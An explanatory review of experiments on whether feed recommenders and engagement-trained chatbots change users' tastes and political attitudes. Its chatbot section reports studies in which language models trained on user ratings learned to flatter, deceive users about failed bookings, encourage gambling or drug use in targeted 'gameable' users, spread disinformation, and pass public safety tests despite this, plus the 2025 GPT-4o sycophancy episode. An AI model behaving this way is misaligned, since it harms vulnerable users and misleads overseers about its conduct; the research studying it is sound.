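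On 6 November, the European Commission issued another preliminary finding, about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Even a myopic recommender could have this effect by correctly predicting that a sad teenager will watch another sad video.

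The case concerns whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced this risk. A company can fail in that duty even if later experiments show only a small effect on the average user, so the finding doesn't measure harm.

Some of the public evidence comes from tests of TikTok's feed. Dittmer (2026), *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes Amnesty International's research, in which the feed could take a child's account from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Such a test can establish what TikTok's feed can show, but not how often real teenagers see it or how much worse it makes them feel. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents, who described severe harm, but interviews can't show what would have happened with a different feed. TikTok calls the European Commission's account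 "fundamentally inaccurate" and had not formally responded by mid-November.

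## What experiments find about tastes and political attitudes

Researchers can open test accounts to find out what a feed shows, but test accounts have no tastes or opinions for it to change. Studies of real people often seem to disagree about whether recommenders change them, partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose a feed starts showing someone more videos against gun control. Four things could change:

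- What the feed shows. It now offers five such videos a day instead of one.
- What the person chooses. They watch three of the five.
- What the person wants. They start to like these videos better than the alternatives, and look for them on other sites.
- What the person believes. They come to oppose a law they used to support.

None of these changes guarantees the next. People may watch a video because the feed offers little else, and a video they disliked can still change their minds. Most of the evidence concerns what feeds show and what people choose, because platforms log both. Researchers can ask about beliefs in a survey. Wants are the hardest to study because researchers have to infer them from choices or ratings, which a recommender can influence without changing anyone's taste.

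### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating beside each item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether such a prediction affects how much people say they like something. In two, people watched television programmes and answered questions immediately afterwards. The third examined the effect within individual participants.

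People's own ratings moved towards the rating the recommender displayed. The size of the shift depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating a number they had recently seen. The effect was linear over the range tested, so doubling the distortion in the displayed rating roughly doubled the shift in people's ratings.

This can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but seeing one moves the rating 30% of the way towards it (an invented figure). If the system predicts 4 stars, the viewer gives 3.3, so the measured error is 0.7 stars instead of 1. The next version of the system then trains on a rating that the previous version influenced.

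It's less clear that anyone's taste changed. Adomavicius and colleagues describe the ratings as "constructed", meaning that people work out how much they liked a programme when asked, and use the displayed prediction as one clue. The prediction may have made the viewer in the example enjoy the programme more, or it may have affected only the rating, because the viewer was unsure how many stars to give. If it changed the viewer's taste, they should still choose more programmes of that kind a month later, when no prediction is on the screen.

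Music and film services face the same difficulty when they measure the diversity of what people consume. If a listener's plays narrow from ten genres to three, their taste may have narrowed, or they may be accepting whatever the service plays next. In the field experiment that temporarily boosted one category, people's later choices reflected both their tastes and a feed updated with new data about them. To separate the two, researchers would have to show everyone the same items after the experiment, as Google did with its ads.

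### Early claims about radicalization on YouTube

In the late 2010s, many people came to believe that YouTube's recommender was radicalizing its viewers. They thought it learned a viewer's initial preferences and then offered increasingly extreme videos, which changed those preferences in turn. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made an influential version of this argument in 2018. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reviews the studies that followed.

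One of the best-known studies, by Ribeiro and others in 2019, covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million people who had commented on them. People who commented on channels at the milder end of the online right were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" channels. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, though the team found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. These results could mean that milder channels serve as a gateway, or that some people were already moving to the right and YouTube's recommendations only reflected that change.

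Audits, in which people or programs follow recommendations by a fixed rule, gave mixed results. Haroon and others used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that the recommender directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Brown and others had real users click through more than 20 recommendations from their own accounts. They found that a person's ideology correlated only modestly with the average slant of the recommended videos, which leaned slightly to the centre-right for everyone.

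Studies of browsing records suggested that people watched radical videos because of preferences they already had. Many views came from links on other websites, and people who watched extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already. But the recommender might have introduced them to those channels before they subscribed.

### Bots that copy real viewers

An audit that finds biased recommendations does not by itself show that they make people's viewing more biased, because viewers might have picked equally biased videos on their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by comparing bots that copied real people with bots that followed recommendations.

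The researchers started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right videos to varying degrees. Mostly far-right histories made up 1.12% of the full sample, so the researchers included far more of them than a random selection would have. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three each used a single method to choose their next 60 videos, taking the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video every time.

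The team scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, and calculated

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

A positive difference means the person watched more partisan videos than a bot that only followed recommendations. The difference was small for centrists. It grew by about 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 in a person's history, so twenty such videos would add roughly 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation on this scale. The bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time.

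Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether the recommender responds too strongly when someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier research had found that such a burst predicts more partisan viewing later. In this experiment, the gap between real people and bots widened after bursts of two to four videos, which suggests that the later viewing came from a change in people's interests rather than from the recommender.

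In a second experiment, bots copied far-right viewers, watching either 30 or 120 far-right videos, and then switched to a centrist's history. In both cases, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch. The homepage took longer to adjust, especially after the longer history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones.

The researchers conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. Their experiment is good evidence only that someone who clicked on recommendations without any preferences of their own would drift towards the centre. The real histories came from people who were choosing from YouTube's recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have watched without a recommender. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that clicks at random will watch far-right videos 10%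 of the time, while a person who seeks them out might watch them 50% of the time, which makes the recommender look moderate. But if that person would have found such videos only 5% of the time by searching, the recommender has increased their far-right viewing tenfold. The records of links from other sites and of existing subscriptions make this less likely, but the bot experiment can't rule this out.

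"Preference" in the formula also includes any taste people had acquired from the recommender before the experiment began. The study measures what YouTube shows and what people choose, and has no data on beliefs. It covers only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed several months of activity into two or three days. It also can't show whether the early critics were right about the YouTube of their time, because the company changed its algorithm in 2019. The company claimed to have cut watch time for "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%.

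### Assigning people to a biased recommender

Researchers can avoid the problem of YouTube's changes by building their own recommender and choosing how biased to make it. Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube, using real videos on gun control and the minimum wage and altered versions of YouTube's actual recommendations. The "slanted" version offered mostly videos from the same side as the one the participant had just watched, and the "balanced" version offered equal numbers from both sides. After an initial video, participants chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. They answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and again immediately afterward.

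In this design, researchers control the options, let people choose among them, and measure both their choices and their beliefs. Across three experiments with 7,851 participants, the slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on hostility to the other party or on opinions about either policy. The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), added a fourth experiment, for a total of nearly 9,000 participants, and reached the same conclusion.

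These experiments were large, but participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Someone who watches half an hour of political videos a day sees nearly 500 times as much in a year. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out radicalization through long exposure or among unusually susceptible people, and that even experiments of this size have trouble detecting small effects. The results are evidence against the idea that one session in a rabbit hole noticeably changes a typical viewer's politics.

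### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

A team of academics and Meta researchers ran much longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. The team altered consenting participants' real feeds for three months and surveyed them. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not block the results, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academics took no money from Meta.

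*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced some users' ranked feed with a chronological one. Users who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 against 1.73 times the average).

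On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of political content by 15.2% and the share of content from untrustworthy sources, normally about 2.6%, by 68.8%. It reduced uncivil posts by 43% and showed people more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, both shares rose by less, and uncivil posts didn't decrease.

Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in political knowledge, polarization on issues or affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. This may be partly because the changes offset each other, since fewer uncivil posts might calm people down while more untrustworthy ones stir them up. People also spent less time on the platform, so they saw fewer posts of every kind. If the one-fifth drop in time applied to Facebook and people scrolled at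 their usual speed, they saw about 9% fewer political posts in total, even though politics took up a larger share of the feed.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how good a ranked feed could be. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Facebook's stock of posts only makes sense with some ranking, because people join groups and follow pages assuming they won't see everything. In a purely chronological feed, whoever posts most often gets the most space. A chronological feed is a convenient experimental baseline, but a platform that wanted to reduce polarization could choose from many other rankings.

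Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, probably because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

### Fewer posts from the same side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. They first found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups with their own political leaning, and 14.7% from the other side. About one in five users got more than three-quarters from their own side.

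The team then randomly split 23,377 users into a group whose feeds ranked like-minded sources lower from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and a control group. The treatment reduced the like-minded share of what people saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources without a clear leaning replaced most of the rest. Uncivil posts fell slightly, from 3.15% of views to 2.81%. Time on Facebook didn't change significantly.

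People saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to or comment on each one they saw, which partly counteracted the change. They were also less likely to engage with any given post from the other side. Nothing in their behavior suggested that three months of a more varied feed had given them a taste for variety.

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. They included affective polarization, how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the measures. On a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.12 would be 3 points. The researchers also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies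 or low digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

This is strong evidence about the change that Nyhan and colleagues made, but the change was smaller than it sounds. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics. An average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day. At the median user's proportions, about 18 of those would be political, and about 10 of the 18 would come from the user's own side. Cutting those 10 by a third removes 3 or 4 posts a day, during an election that participants were also following on television and discussing with their families.

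### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took the ranked feed away from people who already had it. An experiment on X also gave the ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between the two feeds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so they relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used. About 85% said they had complied most or all of the time, and data from a browser extension showed a similar rate among those who installed it.

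The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations. In every political row except polarization, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
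| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, but no effect of switching it off is significant. In raw figures, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

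Three times as many people started with the ranked feed as without it, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect from switching the ranking off. If switching it off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined political measure would have fallen by about 0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed showed people more conservative posts (17.1% of posts versus 14.6%), more posts from political activists, and far fewer from news organizations (11.3% versus 26.7%). People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than appeared in the chronological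 feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see those accounts' posts.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring preferences after removing the recommender. It shows that choices people make under the ranking would still affect their feeds without it. But following an account takes one tap, and many people never remove accounts they've followed, so these follows could persist more from inertia than from a lasting taste.

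The asymmetry has other possible explanations. People who had picked the chronological feed had made an effort to do so, and were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but people who like to control what they see may also react differently to a feed they don't control. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably. The effects may also be specific to X in 2023, since a platform that promoted both sides equally might not move opinion in either direction.

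Even so, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks is large for a change in the order of posts. The result also differs from what Russell predicted. People's views shifted in one direction, but affective polarization stayed the same, and the experiment didn't test whether people became easier to predict.

X's ranking favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company. For years Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, including nearly 2 million daily users, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared this group with users on the ranked feed and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study measured only what people saw. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that Twitter's ranking showed people less news, and possibly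 more moderate news, than a chronological feed, but that people's perceptions of their feeds didn't change to match.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues and the Meta team found no effect on affective polarization, but a more targeted change to the feed can affect it. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested such a change during the 2024 US election, also without X's help. Participants received $20 for installing a browser extension, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Whenever someone opened the "For You" feed, a language model checked the political posts for hostility, such as support for political violence or attacks on opponents. The extension moved hostile posts down for one group and up for another. Participants knew that the extension would alter their feeds, but not in which direction.

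The re-ranking affected how people felt about the two parties. People with less hostile feeds also spent a little less time on X and liked fewer posts, so a company ranking for engagement would have a reason to keep the hostile posts.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested an explanation for some of the earlier null results. Changing how much people see from each side may do little, because most posts from one's own side are not hostile and many posts from the other side are annoying. Removing hostility seems to do more. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues fits this suggestion, since it cut uncivil posts by only about a tenth. However, the chronological feed on Facebook cut them by 43% with no detectable effect on affective polarization. Hostility and incivility are defined differently (a post can be rude without being about politics), so this result doesn't directly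 contradict the finding about removing hostility.

The expert also warned against generalizing. The participants' feeds were already full of politics during the most heated phase of an election, and the researchers measured the effect soon after changing the feed. A change in feelings towards the other party might fade within days.

### Short exposure and saturated users

The longest of these experiments lasted about three months, and most participants had already used the platform for years. If a feed influences people gradually and the influence wears off slowly, an experiment that removes the feed for a few months will detect little of that influence.

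Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ranked feed eventually shifts an attitude by 0.3 standard deviations. The shift builds up on a time scale of 6 months when someone starts using the feed, and fades on a time scale of 24 months when they stop, because they keep the accounts they followed and the opinions they formed. The effects after three months are

new user: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−3/6)) = 0.12

long-term user who stops: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−3/24)) = 0.04

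In this example, switching the feed on appears to have three times the effect of switching it off, although the feed and its total effect are the same in both cases. This resembles the pattern on X. It also shows that switching the feed off can produce a small change even when the accumulated effect is fairly large. If a treatment like the one Nyhan and colleagues used removed a third of the influence, the expected change would be only about 0.01, too small for even their very large experiment to detect.

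Nyhan and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation for Facebook. If years of use had saturated people, recent users should have responded differently from those who had joined long ago, and the study found no sign of this. But few people in the sample would have been new to social media. The researchers suggest longer experiments and experiments on new users. They also point out that reducing like-minded content might lower polarization less than increasing such content would raise it. They tested only the reduction, for ethical reasons.

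Another explanation is that the total effect is small. Most people get political information from many places, and persuasion is difficult in any medium, especially in the last weeks before an election. The Meta experiments can't show whether the feed never influenced people much or whether its influence lasts after people stop using it. Gauthier and colleagues offer evidence for lasting influence, but only on one platform, and the part of their experiment that found an effect had about 1,200 participants.

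A platform can also change the ranking shown to the comparison group without telling the researchers. Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms can modify their algorithms at any time, including during a study. The control groups in the Meta experiments used whatever ranking Facebook and Instagram had in the autumn of 2020. If a company temporarily makes its ranking more cautious for an election, an experiment that compares that ranking with a chronological feed will underestimate the effect of the ordinary ranking.

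### Effects that individual randomization can't detect

All these experiments gave some people a different feed while nearly everyone else kept the old one. This design works less well for feeds than for drugs. People on a social network read each other's posts, so changing one person's feed can affect others, while one patient's pill doesn't usually affect another patient.

Let Tᵢ be 1 if person i has the new feed and 0 if not, and let S be the share of all users who have it. In a simple model, the person's attitude is

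attitude = b + d × Tᵢ + s × S

where b is a baseline, d is the direct effect of having the new feed, and s is the effect of everyone else having it. The two groups in an experiment live in the same society, so S is the same for both, and the difference between them is d. If the company gave the new feed to everyone, attitudes would change by d + s. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.10, the experiment would report almost nothing, while a full launch would shift attitudes by 0.12. The value of s could also be negative, in which case the experiment would overstate the effect.

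In the experiment on like-minded sources, about half of the 23,377 participants got the altered feed. They were roughly one in 20,000 of the 231 million people in the US who used Facebook each month, too few to lead any politician or publisher to change what they posted. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the chronological-feed experiment. Neither that experiment nor their own study of Twitter could capture how a ranking changes what people write.

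Surveys of individuals may also miss effects on a whole society. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what would happen to a political debate if all users had a chronological feed. The analysis assumes that users could then see only the prominent accounts they had already retweeted. In this estimate, engagement fell on average but spread more evenly across those accounts, instead of concentrating on the ones that similar users favoured, so the debate became less segregated. This could happen even if no one's feelings about either party changed, and a survey of affective polarization would measure only those feelings. However, the estimate is a calculation about who engages with whom, and real users might discover new accounts or leave the platform.

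Researchers can also study the feedback between rankings and behaviour directly, by running experiments in which participants' actions change the rankings. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model with experiments of this kind on hundreds of people. Because participants share the consequences of the ranking, these experiments can detect effects that depend on other people's behaviour. The paper finds that rewarding engagement and personalizing rankings both increase extremism and polarization. The main doubt is whether people in a short experiment behave like users who have friends, reputations and sometimes an income to protect.

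A platform could instead randomize whole communities, for example by giving everyone in some cities a new feed and leaving other cities alone. This would capture effects that spread within a city, but at a high cost in precision, because people in the same city tend to resemble each other. With m people per city and a correlation of ρ between the attitudes of people in the same city, N participants provide only as much information as

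N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If a platform surveyed 1,000 people in each of 100 cities and ρ were 0.02, the 100,000 responses would be worth about 4,800. Posts also cross city boundaries, so authors who write for a national audience would still have little reason to change. Randomizing by country would reduce that problem, but there are too few countries to detect a small effect, and their politics differ in too many other ways.

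## Chatbots trained on user approval and engagement

Unlike a recommender, which can only show people what someone has already made, a language model can write a new message in reply to what one person has just typed. If a company trains a chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings or longer conversations, the objective is about as narrow as a feed's, but the chatbot has far more ways to raise its score. Drexler worried about this with XiaoIce in 2019, and researchers have since tested the concern on language models.

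Chatbots differ from recommenders in other ways too. They have learned a great deal about people from their training text, and developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests before any user rates them. People also ask them for advice about their drinking or their marriage. If a chatbot trained on approval does something that no feed does, any of these differences could be the reason. A cleaner test would train two copies of one language model on the same feedback, but let one write freely and make the other choose from a fixed list of replies. None of the experiments below did this, so they can show what a narrow objective produces in a system with many possible actions, but not how much of that behavior is due to the number of actions. Recommenders are also less limited to existing material than this contrast suggests, because creators write new material to suit a feed's ranking.

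### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, a second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For each type of conversation, the researchers collected 160 conversations per round and treated the ten best-rated as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down. After each round, they updated the chatbot with KTO, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

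| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip or a table with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
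| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training and rarely did most of these things, though it was already fairly agreeable about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One likely reason is that the method learns from extremes. A reply the model gives once in 200 conversations appears in more than half of batches of 160, and if the simulated user strongly approves of it, it will be among the ten that training reinforces.

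The advice setting is closest to Russell's argument about click maximizers, because the chatbot gets better ratings later in the conversation by changing what the user does. In the other settings, it mostly exploits what users already reward. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes, such as changes in preferences. They optimized only one or two turns ahead. Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term influence.

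### Targeting the users who reward manipulation

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem would probably not reward it for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

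A hypothetical example shows why a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to encourage only gameable users. Suppose everyone rates a responsible reply 7, while gameable users rate an encouraging reply 9 and other users rate it 3. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating is 7 when the chatbot encourages nobody, 3.12 when it encourages everyone, and 7.04 when it encourages only gameable users. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the 0.04-point gain, but training works on individual conversations, and in those with gameable users the encouraging reply scores 2 points higher.

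With these numbers, encouragement earns more reward on average only when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds two-thirds, so the chatbot needs some clue about who is. In the main experiment, the clue was a line in the user's profile suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, varied the clue. When it was only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it act more cautiously. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to tell users apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

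### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had more trouble recognizing this as harmful, and a real user might too.

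Public tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before. This makes sense because a general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the behaviour. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply, so it's weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

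The study's main weakness is its simulated users. Real booking tools don't always fail, and people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested date from 2024 and are far less capable than the ones companies deploy now.

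### Do larger models resist?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The training method compared five replies to the same message, so it depended more on what the model already tended to write.

In the therapy setting, larger models learned much less targeted harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and political settings, the correlation was positive, at +0.81 and +0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also described users' vulnerability explicitly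 and removed differences in writing style. They infer that larger models respond better to clear signs that caution is needed, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

Safety training seems to explain the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without this training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. But developers couldn't have picked out the risky models beforehand, because a model's behaviour at the start of training did not reliably predict how harmful it would become.

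The models didn't have to cause harm to get good simulated ratings. In the therapy and advice settings, asking the user a question also tended to raise the rating, and some larger models scored well in the therapy setting with little harm. The study doesn't establish that much larger models would behave the same way. It appeared in 2026 but tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations.

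### Competing for buyers, votes and likes

Companies may also train a language model to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. In the version of the experiment shown below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

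| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training, its posts beat the original model's in about 57.5% of contests, and the rate of disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts also won slightly more often after training, but they contained less disinformation.

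El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can make small changes look large. They report a 14% rise in misleading sales claims by Llama, but that is about three more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024 products, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the flagged disinformation may also be ordinary error. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, a change that seems unlikely to attract more readers.

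The models' gains carried over to people in one test. Participants compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But the test covered only one model and one task, and it can't show whether the pitches they chose were the misleading ones.

Simulated audiences may become more realistic as developers train them on real behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts whether someone will like, share, save or dislike an item, based on their past reactions. Its training data came from the logs of 2.5 million users of Chinese-language content. An accurate simulator would let a company optimize text for engagement without showing most drafts to anyone.

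### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Weakening that signal resembles changing one weight in a feed's ranking formula. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because the update combined several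 changes, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

The offline tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call. By Goodhart's law, the A/B test was a poor safeguard because training had partly optimized for people's approval, so flattery that won a thumbs-up in training would probably win one in the test too.

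OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

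In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but it may not help with dependence, since people who come to depend on a chatbot might still report being satisfied months later.

### Live tests of reactions and return visits

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of a chatbot trained partly to get "Love Reactions" on its messages. Users randomly got the original model or one of two trained versions. A moderate weight on predicted reactions raised the rate of real ones by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. The version with the heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to react to a friendly goodbye. A company that wanted long conversations would regard this as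 a failure, so the harm a narrow objective does depends a lot on which reaction it counts.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalize it, but they still have to decide which behaviours are bad.

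Meta has optimized chatbots for engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings to guide reinforcement learning. They found users' own reactions too noisy to use as the main reward, but selected some of the training data using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

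In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbots) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them, among those who did). By comparison, Kuaishou's return-visit system raised app openings by 0.45%. Meta's product was new and probably had more room to improve, so the larger gains don't show that chatbots are inherently easier to optimize than feeds.

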